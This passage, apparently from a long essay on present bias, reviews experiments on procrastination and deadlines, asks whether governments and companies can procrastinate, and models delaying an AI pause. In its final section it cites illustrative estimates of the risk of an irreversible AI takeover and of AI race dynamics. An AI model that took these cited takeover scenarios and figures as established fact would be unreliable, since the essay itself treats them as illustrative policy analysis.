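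In another of their examples, a person without present bias has five periods to do a task, and the net benefit of doing it is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range. An analyst knows the exact chance of completion in each period, the average benefit, how much the benefit varies and the true δ, but has to guess the shape of the benefit's distribution. The table gives the β that the analyst would estimate if they assumed the person was naive.

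| Assumed shape of the distribution | Estimated β (true value: 1) |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

Every wrong guess makes an unbiased person look biased, and some of these curves fit so closely that the analyst would be unlikely to notice the mistake. Martinez and colleagues assume that the cost of filing varies according to the extreme value distribution, the shape that does worst here. Their estimate isn't necessarily wrong, but the last-minute rush is the weakest part of their case. The response to the stimulus payments matters more, because it tested the model on behaviour they hadn't used to fit it.

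Heidhues and Strack show that analysts could learn more about present bias by asking people in each period what they would pay to keep the option of waiting. In their example, five periods of answers reveal almost nothing about β, while twenty allow a close estimate if the analyst already knows δ. Few field studies could collect twenty periods of answers.

Their model also leaves out forgetting, though they point to studies in which reminders affected when people paid parking fines and whether they booked dental check-ups. Forgetting and present bias can work together. *Procrastination and Impatience* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) reports on people who gave up a good return to receive a cheque at once. Of these, 58 per cent took more than two weeks to cash it, and 31 per cent took more than four. Impatience for the money explains why they wanted the cheque early, but not why they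 were slow to cash it. The small effort of cashing it may have put them off each day, or they may have forgotten.

### Do deadlines help?

If people procrastinate and partly know it, deadlines should help them, and they should be willing to set their own. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) reported both results. Participants had three weeks to proofread three texts, and earned 10 cents for each error they found, minus $1 for each day they were late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another chose its own, and a third had only the final date. Many people in the second group set themselves early deadlines, and that group did somewhat better than the third but worse than the first. People seemed to know that they needed deadlines, but not how to set them well.

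Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found the same demand for deadlines but no benefit from them. New York University students had two weeks to alphabetize up to three long lists of words and earned $15 for each list they completed. Between a third and three-fifths of the students who could set a binding deadline for the first list did so. Students with no intermediate deadlines completed 47 per cent of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines 41 per cent, and those who could choose their own 37 per cent. The difference between 47 and 37 per cent is statistically significant.

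The students' attempts show how a deadline can do harm. Those who faced one tended to start shortly before it, and a single mistake made a list invalid. Students who began within a few hours of a deadline had less than a 50 per cent chance of finishing, compared with at least 70 per cent for those who began a week or more ahead. Of all the students who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent never attempted the second.

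Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) also found that regular deadlines didn't help with a long task. Their participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60 per cent managed it when they were free to arrange the hours, but only about 40 per cent did when they also had to meet weekly targets.

Bisin and Hyndman at first explained the disagreement by differences in design. Ariely and Wertenbroch's proofreaders could hand in late or partial work for less money, whereas a student who missed a deadline for a list got nothing for it. A penalty of a dollar a day encourages people to finish on time but still lets them earn something if they are late. Proofreaders can also trade quality against time, so it is harder to tell whether a deadline reduced procrastination or changed how carefully they worked.

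A replication has since made that explanation less convincing. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) preregistered their methods and repeated the proofreading study with 124 people, keeping the late penalties and the payment for partial work. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or earnings. An almost identical run with 120 people the year before gave nearly the same results.

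The replication differed from the original study. The original instructions no longer exist, and the new participants worked online for twice the pay. Participants in the original study apparently completed every task, but fewer than half of those in the replication submitted all three. Evenly spaced deadlines may have improved performance under the original conditions, but the original result no longer supports a general claim that they do.

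These experiments compare extra deadlines with a single final one, so they can't show what happens without a deadline. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, tested that by inviting people to complete an online survey that earned a donation for charity, either within a week, within a month or with no deadline. Completions were lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with no deadline. But in the model, a naive agent without a deadline would put off the survey forever. The one-month deadline may have led people to think they could safely wait, and many may then have forgotten the survey.

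### Putting the measured values into the model

The present bias measured for work is large enough to cause the delays in the earlier examples. With a δ of 0.99, a fully naive agent whose β is below about 0.92 will forever put off the task that costs 100 and yields 10 in every later month. Both estimates of β for work, 0.83 and 0.89, are below that limit, while the estimates for money are above it.

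The measured level of self-knowledge wouldn't stop the agent in this example from delaying endlessly. An agent with a β of 0.83 who foresees 24 per cent of their bias has a β̂ of about 0.96. They therefore expect to do the task next month, and they behave exactly like a fully naive agent. To avoid endless delay, they would need a β̂ below about 0.85, which means foreseeing almost nine-tenths of the bias.

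This calculation treats a month as the present, whereas the experiments measured reluctance to work on the same day. It also applies an average to everyone. At Berkeley, 56 per cent of participants had an estimated β for work below 0.99, but 29 per cent chose more work when it was immediate. Although some of this spread is measurement error, since each estimate rests on a handful of choices, present bias is common but not universal.

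The figure for self-knowledge is also an average, so it can't show how many people are naive. The same average could arise if everyone foresaw a little of their bias, or if a quarter of people foresaw all of it and the rest none. In the model, the first population would delay the example task forever, while a quarter of the second would do it within a few months. The demand for free commitment suggests that more than a small minority are aware of their bias, but we can't infer a person's β̂ from their wish for a deadline.

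How often people delay for ever is even less certain. The tax data include only people who filed, and the laboratory tasks expired after a few days or weeks. In Cerrone and Lades's experiment, 9 of the 125 students never stuffed the envelopes. Bisin and Hyndman's students put their chance of finishing all three lists at between 83 and 90 per cent, then left more than half of the lists undone. One would expect naive agents to fall short of their plans in this way, but some of these students had tried and given up, and others may have decided that $15 wasn't worth the trouble. The experiment ended after two weeks, so it can't show whether the rest would have done the work later or never.

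## Whether a government or a company can procrastinate in this sense

People say that a government is procrastinating when it promises a reform for next year and then, a year later, puts it off for another year. Under the theory, an agent that repeatedly delays is procrastinating only if it also ranks outcomes in a reasonably stable way, gives extra weight to the current period and wrongly predicts what it will do later. One person can easily meet these conditions, but a government or a company may not, because it consists of many people who come and go.

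### Does a group have a stable ranking?

A body that decides by majority vote may have no ranking of its options. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe three voters, here called Ann, Ben and Cat, who are each consistent but differ in patience. Ann cares only about the first year, Ben's δ is one half, and Cat counts all years equally. The table shows how they value three plans for spending over three years.

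| Plan | Spending in each year | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Ann and Cat outvote Ben to replace plan A with plan B. Ann and Ben then vote to replace B with C, and Ben and Cat vote to replace C with A. Such a parliament could drop one plan after another forever without any bias towards the present. Jackson and Yariv prove that, if nothing restricts the possible plans, majority voting produces cycles like this unless a majority of the voters share the same discount factor.

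The theory of procrastination therefore fits a minister, a cabinet or a chief executive better than an assembly that can vote on anything. It also applies only if successive officeholders want some of the same things. A new government may be procrastinating if it wants its predecessor's reform but puts it off until next year, but not if it cancels the reform because it always opposed it.

### Extra weight on the present

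Economists applied the β-δ formula to societies before they applied it to individuals. In Phelps and Pollak's model, each period is a generation. Each generation cares about all its descendants, but it favours itself over its children more strongly than it favours its children over its grandchildren. β measures this extra preference, and Phelps and Pollak call the case without it, where β is 1, "perfect altruism". Each generation chooses how much it saves but can't choose how much its successors save.

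Suppose each generation consumes part of its inheritance and leaves the rest to grow for the next. With logarithmic utility, it leaves a share of βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), which is 82 per cent if β is one half and δ is 0.9 per generation. It would like every later generation to leave 90 per cent, but each of them also leaves 82 per cent. Every generation would prefer to this outcome a rule under which all of them, itself included, left 89 per cent. No generation in this model is naive, since each correctly predicts what the others will do. Because a generation lasts for decades, the model explains low national saving better than it explains why a ministry puts off a decision from one year to the next.

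A group can also give extra weight to the present when none of its members does. Jackson and Yariv's example is a couple, Constantine, whose δ is 0.5, and Patience, whose δ is 0.8. They choose whichever option gives them the larger total utility. They prefer 10 units each today to 15 each tomorrow, because 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both dates are one day further off, they prefer the 15 units each, which are worth a total of 13.35, against 13 for the 10 units each.

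The same two people can put off a task whose cost is immediate. Suppose the task costs each of them 10 when they do it and gives each of them a benefit of 16 one period later.

| When they do the task | Value to Patience | Value to Constantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.80 | −2.00 | 0.80 |
| In 1 period | 2.24 | −1.00 | 1.24 |
| In 2 periods | 1.79 | −0.50 | 1.29 |
| In 3 periods | 1.43 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
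| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patience wants to do the task now, and Constantine never wants to do it. The sum of their values is largest if they wait two periods and then act, although neither of them favours that plan. This is because each period of delay halves Constantine's objection but reduces Patience's support by only a fifth. If they add up their values afresh each period, the best date is always two periods away. If they also believe each time that they will keep to that date, they never do the task, although together they would rather do it now than never. If they foresaw the repeated delay, they would act by the sixth period.

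Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members value consumption within a period in the same way but discount the future differently, the group is present-biased when it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities that gives positive weight to members with different discount factors. They also show that a collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences can be consistent over time only if it uses one member's discount factor and ignores everyone who discounts differently.

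The bias is stronger when the members differ more in patience. Constantine and Patience together value the next period at 0.65 times the present one, and the period after that at 0.685 times the next period. If their discount factors were 0.9 and 0.98, both ratios would be about 0.94, and they would behave almost like one consistent person over a few periods. Disagreement about patience therefore doesn't explain short delays well unless the members disagree a great deal.

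### Must the group start afresh each time?

The couple breaks its plan only because it gives both members equal weight again in every period. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that a group does not have to do this. It stays consistent if the weight of its impatient members shrinks over time at the right rate. Constantine's weight would have to fall from 50 per cent to 28 per cent by the time the task was due, and the couple would then do it as planned.

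Millner and Heal give a case where this seems fair. Twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, split an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her half than Bertha has. A planner who started afresh would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unjust. Millner and Heal therefore expect a fixed group to let past consumption count. This fits the household spending data they cite better than a single shared discount factor does.

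They find fresh weights more plausible when the people themselves change. In their other example, a country discovers oil, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, trading off only their own opinions. Elected governments look more like the oil example, since an impatient voter's ballot doesn't count for less at the next election. When the only question is when to pay out profits, a company is closer to the twins, because a shareholder who wants money sooner can sell shares.

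The experimental evidence doesn't settle whether a government or a company can procrastinate in this sense. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose payments on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. The delays were simulated, with tokens of three colours standing for three periods, and a recipient with a low discount factor got less money for the "later" colours. Millner and Heal object that the planners never returned to an earlier choice when its date arrived, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have kept to a plan. The experiment also tested individuals deciding for a group, which may differ from a group deciding for itself.

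### Rival parties in office

A government can also be present-biased because it may lose office. Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, start from cases such as New Orleans, where the authorities failed for years to improve the flood defences although people knew a severe storm could overwhelm them. In their model, two parties alternate in power, and each values a policy's benefits more while it governs.

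In the simplest version, a party has an even chance of winning each election and cares only about the terms in which it governs. It therefore gives the current term a weight of 1, the next ½ × δ, the one after that ½ × δ², and so on. This is the β-δ formula with a β of one half, although nobody in the model is personally present-biased. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that a policy yields 1 per term, starting in the term when a party adopts it. Citizens gain from the policy if it costs less than 10.

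| Cost of the policy | What the ruling party does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Adopts it at once |
| 1.8 to 5.5 | Waits if its rival is sure to adopt it when in power, adopts it if its rival never would |
| 5.5 to 10 | Never adopts it |

In the middle range, one party may always leave the policy to the other, or both may act at random. If the cost is 3 and both act at random, each ruling party adopts the policy with a probability of 28 per cent, so adoption takes between three and four terms on average. Furusawa and Lai note that a government that was merely short-sighted would either adopt the policy at once or never want it, whereas the ruling party in their model can want it adopted later.

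They call all these delays procrastination, which is looser than the strict definition. At costs above 5.5, the ruling party would rather have no policy than pay for it, so the task isn't worthwhile to the party that must act. Between 1.8 and 5.5 the task is worthwhile, but the parties are competing over who pays, and neither misjudges the other. *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators* (Shi, 2025) studies a similar contest between two present-biased players, such as two countries when only one needs to coordinate international talks.

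### Who makes the mistaken forecast?

A worthwhile task usually stays undone forever only if someone is wrong about what will happen next. In a government, that person may be a minister who wrongly expects a successor to act.

Suppose a different minister holds office in each period and faces the earlier task, which costs 100 and yields 10 a period, with the same β and δ. Acting now is worth 692 to today's minister, and leaving the task to the next minister is worth 704.9 if the next minister does it. If the successor were the last person able to do the task, today's minister would need to be 98 per cent sure that the successor would act before choosing to wait. But a successor who fails to act passes the choice on to someone else. If today's minister believes that every later minister has the same chance of acting, waiting is the better choice as long as that chance is above the 35 per cent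 threshold in Asheim's version of the model. If every minister reasons this way, none of them acts, so the true chance is zero.

So a minister needs only moderate confidence in the whole line of successors, not great confidence in the next one. That seems a more natural mistake than an individual's belief that their own bias will vanish by next month. A minister can also make it without thinking successors will be less biased, for example by expecting them to have more money or a larger majority.

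A missed date is better evidence of a mistake than a minister's private hopes, because the institution put the date in writing. But officials may announce a date to quiet their critics while knowing they will miss it. Decisions that rely on the date are better evidence of what they expect. If a ministry turns down a modest measure because the ambitious one is due next year, it probably expects to meet that date.

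The forecast must also be about the actor's own future willingness to act. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) models negotiators who know how much power they have now but overestimate the chance that events such as elections will give them more. Two parties who each expect to win an election may both hold out for a better deal. One of them is mistaken about the voters, but not about its own future willingness to act, so its delay isn't procrastination in this sense.

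### Governments that foresee the delay

*Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World* (Li, Wong and Zhao, 2026) compares naive and sophisticated governments. It models a government as a series of planners who inherit the present bias of the households they serve. Each planner's "present" ends at a random time, after which another planner with the same bias takes over. A sophisticated planner knows that later planners will share this bias, while a naive one believes they will all be consistent.

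The two planners choose almost the same carbon tax and investment subsidy. The naive planner expects patient successors to build up more capital, which affects the tax in two ways that roughly cancel. It makes saving more attractive, which raises the value of what the planner still consumes today, but it also means that each tonne of carbon will destroy more capital later. The planners differ much more in how they value other measures. The naive one sees less need for the subsidy and for binding its successors, because it thinks they will save enough anyway.

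The planner here decides continuously how much to spend and can always spend a little, so there is no single task to put off. This is probably why naivety doesn't lead to endless delay. A naive government could do much more harm when it faces a one-off decision with a large fixed cost.

A sophisticated government would look for ways to bind its successors, and Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, argue that treaties are one. They derive a government's β as

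β = 1 − (1 − p) × Δ/b

where p is the chance that today's ruling party is in power later, Δ is the extra value of a dollar to whichever party is in power, and b scales the benefit of emitting. If p is one half and Δ/b is 0.4, β is 0.8. Such a government would like its successors to cut emissions by 25 per cent more than they will.

A government can bind later governments by joining a binding treaty. Without present bias, at most three countries join in this model. With present bias (β = 0.8), up to eight join if a country's emissions harm it ten times as much as they harm each of the others. Harstad and Kessler say this could explain why countries keep joining conservation conventions whose text hardly changes when they join. Those countries may be trying to bind their later governments, though some may have joined for prestige.

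Hwang and Möllerström (2017), in *Design of Reforms with Time–Inconsistent Voters*, show that voters who know they are present-biased may restrain themselves by choosing someone more patient than the median voter to decide which reforms come to a vote. This avoids complete procrastination and can lead to gradual reform.

Foresight without such a restraint may achieve nothing. *Now or Never* (Winkler 2009) models successive decision makers who all want more investment in environmental protection, but in the long run none of them invests, whether or not they know about their inconsistency. The result that a sophisticated agent always does a worthwhile task doesn't help if a precaution is so burdensome that those in office would rather never take it. They are then like the person in Crawford's first exercise example, who would stay at home every day even with perfect foresight.

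### Different people, better records

One objection is that a series of ministers is not a single agent that can make a mistake. Each minister declined to take a costly precaution, but none broke a promise to themselves. The theory partly answers this objection because it already treats one person as a series of selves, and the calculation about whether to wait is the same in both cases.

People who procrastinate usually bear the loss themselves, but government officials may not. Someone who never insulates a draughty house keeps paying higher heating bills, whereas a minister who neglects a flood defence may leave office long before the flood. The delay may have been a good choice by the minister's own preferences, in which case calling it harmful means appealing to citizens' long-run interests. That is a reasonable standard for a government, but the failure is then that the minister didn't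 represent citizens well. The minister has made a mistake by their own preferences only if they wanted the task done and would have done it themselves had they known their successors wouldn't.

There is also good reason to expect less naivety in governments and companies than in individuals, because organisations have analysts, minutes and published plans. A ministry that has put something off three times still has the three plans on file, whereas a person might have forgotten. But the analysts would have to forecast whether next year's minister will be any more willing to act, which a careful estimate of costs and benefits doesn't show. Few officials would want to write that their own minister will break a promise. New ministers can also blame the earlier delays on their predecessors and miss any tendency to delay that comes with the office. Whether good records outweigh turnover is an empirical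 question, and these models assume an answer to it.

Estimates of β for individuals are the weakest support for applying the theory to governments. They come mostly from people deciding how much dull work to do themselves, whereas a minister who approves an expensive policy does none of the work, and taxpayers bear most of the cost. A group's bias can instead come from turnover among its members or from their disagreement about how patient to be, so it may be stronger or weaker than their own. In Li and colleagues' model, firms inherit their shareholders' bias, but they would spend nothing on cutting emissions even without it, mainly because everyone else would share the benefit.

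One can't infer the bias from bad results either. Tsukahara, in *Present bias and endogenous fiscal deficits*, adds present bias to an existing model of rival policymakers who share a budget. Under a plausible condition, the outcome is the same as with policymakers without the bias, so one couldn't tell from a deficit which kind of policymaker a country had.

The most defensible way to model an AI pause is to treat the agent as an office, such as a government or the leadership of a company, that different people may hold in turn. Each holder gives extra weight to costs that fall during their own term. The office procrastinates if its holders would rather pause now than never, but keep putting it off because they wrongly expect someone to act later. Any value of β for such an office is an assumption, so calculations that use it can show how a delay would work but not how likely it is.

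## An AI pause as an immediate-cost task

No published model seems to apply the theory of procrastination to an AI pause. The nearest work addresses only parts of the problem. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how the risk of human extinction affects people's patience, but treat present bias as beyond their scope. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (2020) gives firms that prefer immediate gains and politicians who prefer immediate results as examples of the bias, but its model is about tasks in general. The calculations below are therefore illustrative and use assumed numbers.

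The agent is a planner, meaning whoever holds the office that could order a pause. The planner decides once a quarter, is fully naive, and has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.9925 (a discount rate of about 3 per cent a year).

### What the planner gives up and what it gets

The cost, c, is the output and health gains that people go without during the pause. The benefit, v, is the value of living with a lower risk of catastrophe in each period afterwards. Multiplying the fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe by the value of the lives at stake expresses v in the same units as c.

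Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. His baseline is a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI over ten years, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. A pause that removed a tenth of the annual risk would be worth 180 × 0.01 per cent, or 1.8 per cent of a year's consumption, every year. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19. The pause in the examples below costs about half as much, at 2 per cent of one year's consumption. Later work uses far higher risks. The research group AI Futures Project (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, supposes for illustration that 18 months of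 full-speed development, starting from AI that fully automates coding, would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around that figure.

Gan's results fit a task with immediate costs and delayed benefits. In one of his plans, an AI company does nothing but safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 per cent of the value over five years. Under another plan, they lose about half of the two-year value and 4 per cent of the five-year value.

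But not every pause would make users worse off immediately. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. In Gan's model, customers normally get 45 per cent of it, so by his formula such a pause would immediately make their service about 49 per cent more valuable. They would lose only later, because better systems would be delayed. Any immediate cost of this kind of pause would have to come from something else, such as falling share prices, cancelled investment or a fight with the industry.

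The health gains lost to a pause are also less immediate than they look. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could prevent many such deaths. A pause today would delay the cures, but the extra deaths would come years from now, around when the cures would otherwise have arrived. A present-biased planner discounts those deaths by β, like all later consequences. So c should include only the health gains that people miss during the pause, and the later deaths should be subtracted from the benefit. If there are enough later deaths, the pause isn't worthwhile, and putting it off isn't procrastination. In the examples, v is the benefit after this subtraction.

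### When the whole cost falls in one quarter

If the planner bears the full 2 per cent cost in the quarter when it acts, the single-task threshold implies that it pauses now only if v/c is at least (1 − βδ)/(βδ). With βδ at 0.695, this threshold is 0.439, so the benefit must be at least 0.88 per cent of a year's consumption per quarter, or about 3.5 per cent a year. The pause is worthwhile, in the strict sense, once the benefit reaches about 0.09 per cent a year. For benefits between these two levels, a forty-fold range, the planner never pauses, even though it would rather pause now than never.

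The pause that removes a tenth of Jones's baseline risk has a benefit of 1.8 per cent a year, which lies inside this range. Today the planner values pausing now at 39.7 per cent of a year's consumption and pausing next quarter at 40.0 per cent. It waits to gain the extra 0.3 per cent, and because it never acts, it gives up a long-run value of about 58 per cent of a year's consumption. A planner that foresaw its own bias would pause within two quarters.

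These results are sensitive to the assumed β. If β were 0.85, close to the estimates for people doing dull work, the threshold would fall to about 1.5 per cent a year and the naive planner would pause at once.

They are even more sensitive to how large the planner thinks the risk is. If the pause removed half of Jones's baseline risk, v would be 9 per cent a year, and the planner would act immediately even with a β of 0.7. Someone who expected a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every month and thought a pause would remove a tenth of it would put v at more than two years' consumption per year. In the quarterly model, then, present bias can explain delay by a planner who thinks the risk is small but worth reducing, but not by one who sincerely believes it is enormous, unless the cost is also far above 2 per cent.

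Rivalry might explain it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI that continues however patient the players are, so a failure to pause needn't be a sign of present bias. The planner here has no rivals, which is a serious simplification, though perhaps less so for a short pause. In a second model, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research, and 27 per cent if both do. So the leader can get most of the benefit of a one-year pause by itself. If it paused for longer than a year, the follower would overtake it. (These figures inherit the AI Futures Project's assumptions about risk.)

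Extinction risk can also reduce the incentive to act by increasing ordinary impatience. Growiec and Prettner show that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction should discount the future more, because they may not be there to enjoy it, and that this makes investment in preventing extinction less attractive. In the formula, this heavier discounting lowers δ and leaves β unchanged. An unavoidable extinction risk of 1 per cent a quarter would more than double the benefit needed to make the pause worthwhile, from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent a year. But it would raise the benefit needed to make the naive planner act only from 3.5 to 3.6 per cent, because that threshold depends mostly on β.

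### When the cost is spread over a year

Now let the pause last m quarters and cost k per quarter, with the benefit of v per quarter starting when it ends. Assume for now that once the planner starts the pause, it runs its full length.

Starting next quarter instead of now moves the whole schedule back by one quarter. The instalments in between fall due either way, so they cancel, and only three items are left:

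- Starting now adds an instalment today, which feels like k.
- Waiting adds an instalment m quarters from now, which feels like βδ^m × k.
- Waiting also loses the first quarter of benefit, which feels like βδ^m × v.

The planner therefore starts now if βδ^m × v is at least k − βδ^m × k, or

v/k ≥ (1 − βδ^m)/(βδ^m).

With m = 1, this is the earlier threshold. With four quarters, δ⁴ is 0.970 and βδ⁴ is 0.679, so the right-hand side is 0.472. That is slightly higher than before, but k is now 0.5 per cent of a year's consumption instead of 2 per cent, so the benefit has to be at least 0.236 per cent a quarter, or about 0.94 per cent a year. The planner who would put off the pause worth 1.8 per cent for ever when the cost came all at once starts it immediately when the cost is spread over four quarters.

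Spreading the cost works because the planner then saves less by delaying but loses about as much. If the whole 2 per cent is due at once, waiting one quarter postpones all of it and saves a felt cost of 0.61. If it is spread over four instalments, three of them fall later anyway, so waiting in effect postpones only one and saves 0.16. In both cases the delay loses one quarter of benefit, which feels like about 0.31, so the planner waits when the cost is due at once and acts when it is spread.

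Spreading the same total cost over two years would lower the threshold further, to about 0.52 per cent a year, but only if the planner also feels the cost gradually. If markets fall on the day of the announcement, or the planner has to win its hardest political fight before the pause can begin, much of the cost comes upfront even if the lost output builds up slowly.

### If the cost rises while the planner waits

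A pause may become more expensive as AI accounts for more of the economy. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) expects this because human-level AI would be so valuable that both the temptation to continue and the lobbying against a pause would be intense.

If the cost of the one-quarter pause grows by a proportion g each quarter, the planner saves less by waiting, and the threshold for v/c falls by exactly g. With cost growth of 10 per cent a quarter, the minimum benefit at which the planner acts falls from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent a year. A foreseeable rise in cost therefore makes a naive planner somewhat more willing to act.

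But the planner has to foresee the rise in cost. Suppose the benefit is 3 per cent a year. A planner that expects the cost to rise by a tenth pauses at once. One that expects the cost to stay the same waits. Next quarter it finds that the cost is 2.2 per cent, and the benefit it thinks would justify pausing has risen to 3.9 per cent a year. If it keeps expecting each rise to be the last, it never pauses.

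With a benefit of 1.8 per cent a year, even the planner that foresees the rising cost keeps waiting. After eight years, the cost has grown to about 42 per cent of a year's consumption, and the planner would rather never pause than pause then. An observer who arrived at that point would have no reason to suspect procrastination, although the planner had spent the previous eight years wanting to pause.

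The benefit might grow too, if more capable systems are more dangerous. The temptation to delay then depends on how fast v rises compared with c. Dickens also mentions that the political part of the cost could fall, because the public may demand a pause if AI starts taking people's jobs.

### If there is a last date

A pause may do no good if it comes too late. In Gan's single-company model, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. At the start, a month's pause for safety research removes about a twelfth of all the danger ahead. The value of a month's pause then falls, and it turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the existing system is itself dangerous to keep running and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. That date ranges from month 14.8 to month 16.7,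 depending on how the company uses its computing power during the pause.

If the planner knows the last date for a pause, it acts by then, because on that date it must choose between pausing immediately and never pausing, and the pause is worthwhile. Suppose the last date for the pause worth 1.8 per cent a year is five years away. The naive planner waits the full five years and loses benefits worth about 9 per cent of a year's consumption, compared with 58 per cent if it never acted. These examples assume that the danger is already present, so every quarter of delay leaves people exposed. If all the danger lay beyond the last date, waiting until then would lose nothing.

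Nobody knows the last date for an AI pause, though. In Gan's model, it depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which he says nobody has measured. A planner that doesn't know the date risks losing the whole benefit by waiting, instead of one quarter's worth. Waiting gains it 0.3 but could lose it 40, so it pauses at once if it thinks there is at least a 0.75 per cent chance that the opportunity will disappear before next quarter.

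So to put the pause off indefinitely, this planner must be wrong about itself and also nearly certain that it has time. The second mistake causes much of the harm, because even a 5 per cent chance of losing the opportunity each quarter would mean a 64 per cent chance of losing it within five years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a long global halt, responds similarly to the suggestion to wait and pause later, arguing that the limits should be conservative because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. A pause also takes time to organise, as Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, so the decision has to be made before the last date for stopping.

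A crisis might make the planner act sooner. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) considers a student whose bias changes from day to day. If there is a constant chance each day that the bias vanishes, the student's expected delay is limited, because the student does the work on the first unbiased day. Similarly, if an alarming accident or a change of leader had a 5 per cent chance each quarter of removing the planner's bias, the planner would act after about five years on average. If there were also a 5 per cent chance each quarter of losing the opportunity to act, and the planner ignored that risk, it would act in time in only about half of cases.

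### If the planner must renew the pause every quarter

The low threshold for a year-long pause is based on the assumption that a planner who starts the pause will finish it. If the planner must instead decide each quarter whether to continue, the result depends on when the costs and benefits arrive. The table shows the smallest annual benefit, as a percentage of annual consumption, at which the naive planner continues. In every column, the benefit is for the complete four-quarter pause, the total cost is 2 per cent, and a planner that stops can resume later from the same point.

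| Quarters left | Even cost, benefit only on completion | Even cost, each quarter brings a fourth of the benefit | Cost rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, benefit only on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 1.41 |

In the first column, renewal does no harm. The thresholds fall as the end approaches, so a planner that starts will finish.

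In the second column, each quarter of the pause protects people a little more. This makes the pause easy to abandon, though it seems like an advantage. A delay before the first quarter postpones all four parts of the benefit, while a delay before the last postpones only one, even though the immediate cost of each quarter is the same. A planner facing a total benefit of 1 per cent a year pauses for one quarter, lifts the pause for what it thinks will be a single quarter, and never resumes it.

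In the third column, lost growth builds up, so the gap between what AI could have done and what it does is small in the first quarter and larger in the fourth. This makes the pause very easy to start and hard to finish. With a benefit of 1 per cent a year, the planner abandons the pause half-way and has lost 0.6 per cent of a year's consumption for nothing, as happens to the agent in the earlier chapter's two-stage project when the easier stage comes first.

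A pause may also bring less with each renewal. In Gan's two-country model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent with no pause, 27 per cent if both countries pause for one year, 7 per cent after two years and 2.3 per cent after three. The third year removes less than a tenth of what the first did. (This assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If it lasts until both have finished, a two-year pause leaves the chance at 79 per cent.)

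Countries can fail to renew a pause even without present bias. In the same model, two governments review their agreement at intervals, and computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year of pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Each side therefore needs more monitoring to deter the other, and after month 18.9 the monitoring would cost more than either gains from cooperating. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

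The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. But his governments have no present bias and predict their own future behaviour correctly, so they aren't procrastinating if they let the pause lapse in month 19. To distinguish them from the planner in the table, one would need to know whether the government that lifted the pause expected to restore it.

### If a modest measure is also available

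A planner can usually take a smaller step than a full pause. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 recommendations, one of which is that the United States and China jointly prepare ways to verify restraint. The AI Futures Project lists four options, from a simple temporary pause to a cap on each company's monthly risk. It considers the cap best, but the cap needs more preparation. It suggests starting with the simplest option and working up.

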